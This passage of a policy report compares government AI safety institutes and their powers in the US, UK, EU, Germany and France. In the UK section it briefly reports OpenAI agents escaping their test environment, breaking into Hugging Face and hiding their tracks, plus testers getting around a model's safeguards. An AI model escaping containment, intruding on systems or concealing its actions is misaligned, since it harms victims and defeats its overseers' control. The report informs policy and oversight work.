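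By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST did not name the newcomers when it gave that figure, and its March presentation had listed only the founding members. The total also depends on how agencies are counted. The March list, for example, counts the NSA separately although it is part of the defence department.

TRAINS is closer to a multi-agency body than most arrangements involving a safety institute. The American agencies join a project that the centre leads, whereas Japanese ministries sit on committees that shape their institute's programme. The centre passes the findings to national security officials for use in their own work. NIST calls the centre a "central hub" for model testing within the government.

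The taskforce pools experts and shares information. In NIST's description, the chair has no power to order an agency to run a test or to act on the result. If the Energy Department needed its physicists for more urgent work, the centre would have to persuade the department to lend them.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that put other agencies in charge of an important part of this work. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft in late May.

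*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House order, deals mainly with cybersecurity. It instructs agencies to strengthen their networks and to set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. Section 3, on frontier models, gives the lead to the Treasury, the defence department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. They must consult, among others, the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The order does not name the centre.

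The leading agencies had sixty days to create two things. One was a classified benchmarking process to measure how capable AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves this determination to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the defence department. NIST is not on this shorter list, so Commerce has a say in designing the process but no guaranteed say in the decision.

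The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government may therefore see a model well before the public does.

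The order rules out basing a mandatory licence or permit on any of this. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the testers find.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned that major developers might not take part, that the criteria might cover too few models, and that thirty days might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing budgets, and that storing confidential details of the most capable models in government systems would make those systems an attractive target for spies and criminals.

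The same analysis mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This makes it harder to tell how voluntary developers' cooperation is. They may reasonably suspect that the government has firmer measures available if cooperation fails, and some may share their models partly for that reason. The government can also stop a model in some circumstances, even though the centre has no such power.

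The centre still has a role under the order. The centre's task list limits it to leading unclassified evaluations, which leaves room for a classified process elsewhere, and the NSA knows far more about offensive cyber operations than a standards agency does. The order's benchmarking process does not cover biological and chemical risks, so TRAINS, the taskforce the centre chairs, still matters there. But cyber capabilities were a large part of the centre's work. The NSA and CISA, both members of TRAINS, now lead a process in which the centre's parent agency is only consulted.

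### A framework without a published text

The administration roughly met its deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

The secrecy strengthened an objection to the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy paper by Mingyan Liu, argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process can tell. A weak test could pass a dangerous model, while an overly strict one could keep a harmless model from the hospitals and banks that might have used it to find security holes.

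Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and do not depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Currently, a rural hospital or a local bank cannot find out how to qualify.

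There is good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret, because developers could train a model to do well on published questions, and a published threshold would reveal to foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous. But assessors with security clearance could still review it. A weakness of the proposal is that these research centres already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be better protected against pressure from developers than from the defence department. They could still catch technical errors, which are the paper's main concern.

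### The Super Intelligence Force

Until the autumn of 2026, these arrangements had no obvious equivalent to Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members:

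- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, chief technology officer at the Pentagon
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the civil service

The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

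This makes the Force a national AI council of officials, though much smaller than Japan's, which includes the whole cabinet. Its strength is its short route to the president, since Clayton can take a disagreement between agencies to Wiles without first getting a dozen departments to agree on a text. But it depends on the president's continued interest, because he created it by announcement and it can fade away just as easily.

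None of the four men named works for the Commerce Department. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that neither the centre nor its host has a seat on the Force. The centre would have to pass its findings to the Force through somebody else, perhaps the Pentagon, which belongs to TRAINS, or the White House officials who have taken a growing interest in the centre.

In late September, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, leading companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. The centre has not been assigned this task, but it would be a natural candidate because it already has testers and agreements with some of the developers. It would need more than $10 million a year to do the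 job properly.

### Who runs the centre

The centre is formally part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. Its leadership has been unstable since April 2026, when it hired a director who was dismissed within days. A successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, an agency with many other responsibilities, has since also served as the centre's acting director.

At about the same time, the White House became involved in managing the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report that the news website The Information published on 12 October. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick himself had invited two presidential advisers six months earlier to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The administration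 now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two advisers.

A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. In the official's view, the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions about AI. The Commerce official, by contrast, described an invitation.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Together, the reports make a shift of control likely, but they do not establish that the three transfers have gone ahead.

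### The halt in publication

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre because of national security concerns. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test results for frontier models. Budd (2026) supported a strong role for the NSA but asked that the centre continue its work alongside the agency and publish its research where possible.

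His main argument was that companies and researchers use the centre's findings, including its reports of security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to decide which models are safe to build on. An engineer at a small software firm can't access a classified benchmark or run a comparable test. The Associated Press reports that Congress began asking in August why publication had stopped, and that OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

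The centre continued to publish some work after the reported instruction to halt. NIST lists several items from the summer or later, including assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models by the Chinese company Z.ai, and an account of joint work with the British institute. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June and GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so both assessments came after the instruction. Two more documents bear the centre's third name. One describes how developers can prepare for and respond to incidents during training and testing. The other is a draft on uplift testing, open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

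Either the instruction covered only some kinds of report, or officials have since relaxed it. The list is still poor evidence that the centre can publish whatever it finds, because a critical report on a Chinese model suits the administration's policy and annoys no American company. A report on a serious fault in a popular American model, published against the developer's wishes, would be stronger evidence.

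The centre's agreements make such a report unlikely anyway. Developers share unreleased models on the understanding that the results will stay confidential, as they did before the White House took a closer interest. The public has therefore lost less information about unreleased American models than the dispute might suggest.

### Lost independence or greater influence

Critics of the new arrangement fear that political staff could alter or withhold the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these positions. Even without falsifying a result, a tester who reports to a presidential adviser may choose a less awkward model to test or describe a finding in milder terms.

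Supporters say an office with little money and no permanent director, several levels below the president, is easy to ignore. They think that if its officials work beside Kratsios and Cairncross, their results may inform decisions within hours and the office's budget may grow.

Executive Order 14409 gives this argument some support. The NSA's director must consult Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Kratsios, the president's science adviser, before deciding what counts as a covered frontier model. Officials from the centre who worked for either man could therefore influence that decision, even though the order gives NIST no part in it. Reuters also describes the centre as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, which suggests that consultation is more than a courtesy.

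The two readings are compatible, since an adviser can gain influence by giving up the freedom to contradict the boss in public. So far, though, the drawbacks are easier to document than the benefits. Two directors have left, the acting director has another full-time job, and members of Congress have had to ask for reports that used to appear routinely. Nobody has yet announced a larger budget or identified a decision that changed because the centre's staff were closer to the White House.

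Looking at who can stop a report would help tell the readings apart. If the centre's technical staff decided what their tests showed, and presidential advisers decided only what to do about it, the centre's closeness to the White House would do little harm. Britain and Japan also place their institutes within the ordinary structure of government. The problem in the United States is that the rules are unpublished and the reporting line is partly informal, so even a member of Congress cannot easily find out who made a particular decision.

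### Personal data and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no national data protection authority like those in Japan or Europe, and no general federal law on personal data for one to enforce. Protection depends on the type of data and the state where a person lives. For example, the federal health department enforces privacy rules against hospitals and health insurers, and California has its own privacy agency. Rules on the government's own data come mainly from the Office of Management and Budget.

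The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, fills part of the gap. Its main tool is a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promises to keep conversations private and then sells them, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deception. It generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under this law. It usually has to obtain an order against the company first, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. The FTC also enforces a specific law on children's data online.

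These orders can cover AI models as well as data. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The FTC can also demand information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing, as it did in September 2025 when it asked seven firms how they protect children who use companion chatbots.

Ferguson's seat on the Super Intelligence Force therefore puts the FTC, the country's nearest equivalent to a data protection authority, on its AI council. Japan's data protection commission has a similar place on that country's AI strategy bodies. It is uncertain whether Ferguson would use the seat to defend a case against a major developer. The FTC was designed as an independent commission with members from both parties, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the Force answers to him.

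The centre and the FTC have no comparable link. The FTC was not a founding member of TRAINS, which deals with national security, and the centre's task list does not include it among the agencies to coordinate with. The centre's testers may learn things that a consumer protection agency could use, for example that a chatbot repeats other people's medical details, but they would be working under an agreement that keeps the results confidential.

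The chatbot with two faults would be handled differently in the United States than in Japan. State laws would require the company to tell many of the people affected by the leak, and the FTC could investigate whether the company's privacy promises had been false. The centre, the NSA and CISA would deal with the help with cyberattacks, but none of them can order a withdrawal under the voluntary framework. The FTC might also be able to act on that fault if the company had advertised its safeguards as reliable, but it would find it harder to pursue a company that had made no such claim.

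## The United Kingdom: a research institute inside government

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money and staff than the American centre, and in 2026 it too moved closer to the head of government. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that hosted AISI and moved the institute into his own office. AISI still can't make a company hand over a model for testing, and MPs and ministers spent the autumn debating whether the law should give it that power.

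### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million in initial funding. Its three jobs were to research the safety of advanced AI, find uses for AI in public services, and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. That November its research team became the AI Safety Institute, while the other two jobs stayed in the host ministry as ordinary policy work.

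*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. The first evaluations were to cover misuse (in cybercrime or weapons development, for example), harm to society (including bias and loss of privacy), the strength of a model's safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system.

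The ministry, usually called DSIT, also set limits on the institute's role. The institute would not regulate companies or determine how the government regulated them. It would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. For access to models, DSIT relied on a pledge that leading developers had made to the Taskforce, and it hoped they would extend the pledge to the institute.

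In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, as Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused such testing.

In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the minister told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. The team would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. The change was larger than the minister suggested, since bias had been among the subjects of the first planned evaluations. Other DSIT programmes dealt with bias from then on.

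AISI is based on a ministerial policy paper, not a statute, so ministers can change its name, tasks or host by announcement, as their American counterparts can with the US equivalent.

### Into the prime minister's office

Burnham used that freedom in July 2026. He scrapped DSIT and made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet, as Stanciuc reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). Three days later, the Cabinet Office press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced the transfer of responsibility for AISI to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

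The government has not published a simple current figure for the institute's budget. In 2023 DSIT promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute still needed it. An Associated Press comparison with the American centre implies about $80 million a year. AISI may soon have more. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, mentions another £500 million from the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, but that sum must also pay for AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

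AISI has about 200 staff, by the Japanese institute's count. Narayan said in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that more than a hundred of them are technical experts. The institute pays less than the private sector, yet *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government. Japan's institute, which has a similar pay disadvantage, has struggled to grow past thirty staff. Early access to unreleased models may be part of AISI's attraction, because few employers other than the developers can offer it.

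### The AI Taskforce

The prime minister's office also contains the AI Taskforce, which Burnham created in July. It directs the government's AI strategy and leads the adoption of AI in public services. Safety testing is not its main work, and it is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister, while the Taskforce answers to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant. Ollie Ilott, who was the institute's first director, is the official in charge, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

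The July announcement put AISI in the same office as the Taskforce but not under the Taskforce's direction. The clearest connection between them is Jade Leung, who had two full-time roles, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back from both at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

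Leung can now tell the Taskforce what a test result means for an AI tool it wants hospitals to adopt, for example. But the new posts are a weaker link than before, when she advised the prime minister while helping to run the institute's research. The government has promised to appoint a new adviser, who may have no connection with AISI.

Narayan's speech gives some idea of how the work is divided. He described the institute's scientists as the people who understand how advanced systems behave, and gave them a significant role in shaping technical standards, which Britain wants to discuss during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Cabinet Office's press release of the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), assigned the "wider work" on AI to the Taskforce.

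He also compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws to protect children had achieved little because the state had no capacity to enforce them. The comparison is awkward for AISI, which has no equivalent of the inspectors' power to enter a mill without the owner's consent.

The Taskforce's success depends on ministries and businesses using more AI, so its officials might not welcome a finding that a popular model is unsafe for the purpose they have in mind. But they can act on such a finding before a hospital buys the model, whereas an institute in a distant research agency might never hear about the purchase.

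### From an expert council to a cabinet committee

Britain's national AI council, the AI Council, was founded in 2019 and made up of outside experts from business, universities and public bodies. In January 2021 it published a roadmap that called for a national AI strategy, and the government produced one that September. The government closed the council in 2023, while it was assembling its own experts in the Frontier AI Taskforce.

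The Taskforce had an External Advisory Board, which later advised the institute. The board's first members included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The board only partly replaced the disbanded AI Council, which had advised on skills, data and the use of AI by ordinary businesses as well as on research.

On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, a council of ministers that he will chair. In British practice, a cabinet committee's decisions bind the whole government. AISI can only advise, but the committee could settle the matter if, for example, the health department wanted to keep using a model that AISI considered dangerous.

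### How findings reach ministers

The institute tested two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although Anthropic had no legal duty to allow it. The testers found ways around Fable 5's safeguards. By June 2026 the work had come up in the House of Lords, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Both models were unavailable worldwide at the time. The minister answering for the government cited access to the models as evidence of the institute's importance, and said that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation.

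The finding had therefore reached a minister and Parliament, but the minister mentioned no British decision that followed from it. The American government, by contrast, made Anthropic suspend access to a model. British officials had good information about the two models but no comparable way to act on it.

A letter that AISI's directors sent to the prime minister on 29 November produced a faster response. The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) dealt with AI systems that help to build their successors. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, summarises the letter's evidence, which came from the institute's own tests and from developers' internal data. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers now directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from half a day at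 the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI models led 26 per cent of its research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. On the Monday, he had the letter published, announced the cabinet committee, and told senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He called for an international agreement under which developers report incidents quickly and independent experts check how they manage risks.

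AISI's route to the top of government is about as quick as an institute could hope for. But several of the most striking figures in the letter came from the companies, and AISI cannot demand the records behind them. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he did not order them to accept it.

### Working with the security agencies

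AISI has relied on the security agencies from the start. In 2023, DSIT planned for it to draw on defence and intelligence expertise. The minister who announced its new name in 2025 said it would work with partners across government, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces. In a written answer to Parliament in March, Narayan (2026) confirmed that the institute works with the national security community as well as with companies.

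In a newer project, AISI is working with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend their networks, on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In the summer of 2026, agents from an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment, broke into the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), links such incidents to the government's decision to create a response team for AI agents.

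The cyber centre has experience of containing an attack across many networks, while AISI's staff know how an agent behaves when it meets an obstacle. An agent can copy the same mistake into hundreds of systems within minutes, so responders may have to decide in advance who can disconnect which systems. The government is also examining how companies should report near misses, in which an agent does something dangerous but causes no harm.

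DSIT originally planned for AISI to also reach the rest of government through DSIT's Central AI Risk Function, a unit that collected information on AI risks for policymakers. AISI was to keep the unit up to date on technical developments. In this work, as in its projects with the security agencies, the institute shares information and expertise but does not give other departments instructions.

### The data protection regulator and its partners

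Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has many of the powers that AISI lacks. It can demand information from a company, inspect how the company handles personal data, and order it to change or stop that handling. For a serious breach, it can impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for a board-led Information Commission to replace the ICO. The Act also adds powers to summon people for interviews and to make a company pay for an expert's technical report.

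In October 2023 the ICO sent the social media company Snap a preliminary enforcement notice about My AI, a chatbot popular with teenagers, because it suspected that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to privacy. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering the chatbot in Britain until it had made a proper assessment. Snap did a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without an order. AISI could have tested My AI but had no power to make Snap redo its assessment.

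The regulator's authority covers only personal data. In the case of the chatbot with two faults, the ICO could deal with the leaked diagnoses but would have little basis for acting on the help with cyberattacks. AISI is equipped to study that help but has no power to issue orders.

The ICO coordinates with three other regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which it founded in 2020 with the Competition and Markets Authority and Ofcom, the communications and online safety regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. A bank that wants to use an AI adviser, for example, may have to satisfy both the financial regulator and the ICO. In 2024 the forum opened a trial advice service to give businesses joint answers to questions that involve more than one regulator. The forum has no legal powers, and each member decides cases under its own law. The Joint Committee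 on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists fragmented regulation among the problems with Britain's existing protections.

The founding paper did not give AISI a formal link with either the ICO or the forum. DSIT promised that the institute would share findings with regulators where appropriate, but did not name any regulators or set out a procedure. The announcement of the institute's move in July 2026 did not add a procedure either. The bodies can cooperate by agreement, for example to find the cause of a leak. But a developer that shares a model in confidence will want to know whether the results could be used in an investigation. Without a published rule, the institute has to answer case by case.

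### The argument over legal powers

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. By mid-October 2026 the government had not introduced a law on frontier AI, according to Rough's briefing. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power. Neither the manifesto promise nor the Act changed what the institute can do.

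MPs argued for change on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which praised AISI's work but identified ten gaps in the country's safety arrangements. The missing safeguards include a legal right of access to models, mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on developers' safety claims, and a power to halt a deployment. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a risk. In its view, the government must decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision.

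Cavanaugh and Camilleri also worry that AISI depends on the goodwill of a few developers, and they consider its access to new models under threat. They still judge it highly effective, and mention the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found before models were released. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, no longer treats tests as enough. Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, reports an interview in which he called testing "good but clearly insufficient".

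The case against making AISI a regulator is that it might learn less from companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns against the change and proposes making AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it is much harder to make the company's engineers explain where they think the model is weak. They may be more candid with a visiting researcher than with someone who can fine their employer.

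This is a good argument against giving AISI the power to punish companies. It is a weaker argument against a right of access, because the developers most likely to refuse a voluntary test are the ones whose goodwill the institute does not have. The powers could also be split between bodies. After a plane crash in Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence, but the Civil Aviation Authority decides whether an airline may fly. Similarly, AISI could have a right to test models while a minister or regulator decided what to do about the results. The human rights committee wants a separate new regulator "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

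An arm's-length institute with a right of access would need a clearer duty to answer Parliament's questions, because AISI is already hard for MPs to question. In September the chair of what was then the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date AISI eventually offered fell in a parliamentary recess. AISI gave evidence on 13 October, after the committee had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute.

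Ministers have started to seek powers over AI companies through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not become law by the end of November. In October they tabled a new clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Enforcement abroad would be difficult, since most developers of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China. The government could probably put the most pressure on a company through its business in Britain, but this would give it little influence over a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download.

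If the clause passes, the government will need people who can carry out the tests, and most of its experts on frontier models work at AISI. Developers might then see the institute as part of the enforcement system, even if its legal status stays the same.

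## The European Union, Germany and France: institutes alongside regulators

EU law already gives the European Commission the right to inspect frontier models, a power British MPs asked for in November 2026. The Commission's AI Office tests models and enforces the EU's AI Act. Germany and France also have national institutes, but these have no power over companies. Both countries therefore have to work out how an institute that relies on developers' goodwill should deal with regulators at home and in Brussels.

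### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for systems. A system, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, is a product that runs on a model.

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive powers over developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities oversee most AI systems and can make a company correct a product or take it off the market.

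The boundary between the two moved in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified parts of the AI Act, made the AI Office the only supervisor of many systems as well. The work now divides as follows:

| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| Systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions | AI Office |
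| Systems in very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
| Most other systems | National market surveillance authorities |
| High-risk systems for policing, migration, courts and elections | Data protection authorities, or other bodies with the same independence |
| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

If OpenAI offers a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a German software company builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, the AI Office supervises the model and the German regulator supervises the tool. National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company made both the model and the system, including medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and certain systems from banks.

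The AI Office has strong powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order the company to explain how a system works. A company that refuses risks a fine and then daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. Before the AI Office takes a system off a national market, it must notify that country's regulator.

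A national regulator that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office must say within four months that it will use its powers or explain why it won't, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

Many of the rules do not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Regulators can already enforce the bans on certain practices. The newest ban, on systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

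### The AI Board and the data protection authorities

The AI Board is where member states share information and look for a common position. Each country sends one representative, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The Board advises the Commission and helps national regulators interpret the law consistently, but it cannot direct anyone. The AI Office has to consult the Board before evaluating a model but does not need its approval.

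Data protection authorities have a stronger claim to supervise some high-risk systems. For systems used in policing, migration, courts and elections, a member state must appoint either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The rule also covers biometric systems, such as face recognition, that authorities use for these purposes. Germany and France have made this choice differently.

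Whatever a country chooses, its data protection authority keeps its GDPR powers. It can investigate a chatbot that leaks personal data even if the AI Office supervises the chatbot. The July amendments also help public bodies that protect fundamental rights get technical documents. These bodies can ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company if necessary.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Under the AI Act, it is also the market surveillance authority for the AI systems those institutions use, and it sits on the AI Board as an observer. If the Commission used a program to sort job applications, the EDPS would supervise it. The AI Office would be a poor choice of supervisor because it is part of the Commission. The EDPS can fine an institution up to €1.5 million, far less than the maximum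 for a large company.

### Why the AI Office belongs to the institutes' network

The AI Office seems unusual in its network because most of the other institutes cannot give orders. The Commission hosts and steers it, and its main powers come from a law that only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can change. That gives it a firmer legal basis than the American centre or the British institute.

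The AI Office belongs to the network because of the work it does. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition that governments agreed in Seoul in 2024, which covers institutions that support research, testing or guidance on AI safety and doesn't exclude regulators. The AI Office needs the same evaluation methods as the other members, since it has to test models before it can enforce some of the rules on them.

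The European Commission can also demand much deeper access than the others usually get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what a request may cover, including the source code, the computers that host the model, and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging during a test so that the company cannot record what the testers ask.

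The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous twelve months. This is a sensible precaution, but it may narrow the choice of experts, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

Staffing is probably the AI Office's main weakness. The July amendments call for adequate resources and enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leave the amount to the EU's ordinary budget procedure. The British institute has no law to enforce, yet it has more than three times as many staff as the AI Office.

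The AI Office also cannot replace a national institute on national security, which remains each member state's responsibility. Pralle and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's effects on the EU market. A weakness in one country's power grid or armed forces may be serious for that country without meeting the definition.

### Germany's virtual institute

Germany supported the Seoul statement in May 2024, but its National Security Council, a committee of ministers under the chancellor, did not decide to set up an institute until 8 June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the institute is to analyse what modern models can do, assess their effect on German cybersecurity, and develop standards with partners abroad. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz*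 (2026) also lists examining laws for use in a crisis among its tasks.

The German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) began as a virtual organisation drawing on two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the cybersecurity agency, covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) covers safety. It was at work by early August, and the government announced the institute's formal launch in Berlin on 31 August. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) names the digital and interior ministries as its joint founders.

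No statute defines the institute, so a later government could change it as easily as this one created it. The National Security Council is the closest equivalent here to a national AI council. It has authority to settle disputes between ministries, but AI is only one of its subjects.

#### What should it study?

The council's decision focuses on cybersecurity. The digital ministry has since promised a second phase, in which the institute would have more staff and cover more subjects. It would also study the opportunities of advanced AI and share security findings with businesses and civil society.

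The industry association Bitkom wants Germany's AI security institute to have a narrow research mandate, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) favour a broader remit that extends to privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals and law enforcement (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*).

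Some of these researchers developed an earlier concept for the institute with colleagues in Oxford, Freiburg and Saarbrücken. One of them, Kevin Baum, says in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* that the aim is to avoid adding another research centre to a fragmented field. He describes the institute as a roof, with links to developers, industry, science, standards bodies and authorities.

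A middle course would be to define the remit by how severe the danger is. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should look beyond general-purpose models to specialised ones that could do similar damage, such as models trained on genomes that might help someone design a pathogen. They also warn that defining frontier AI too widely could give the institute more work than it can handle. A vague remit also causes problems, because a company deciding whether to share an unreleased model needs to know what the institute will look for and who else may see the results.

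#### Pay and legal form

The digital minister wants the institute to employ world-class experts. German law makes this difficult, because a body that depends on federal money generally cannot pay its staff more than comparable federal employees. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) calls for a statutory exemption and, in the medium term, access to classified information.

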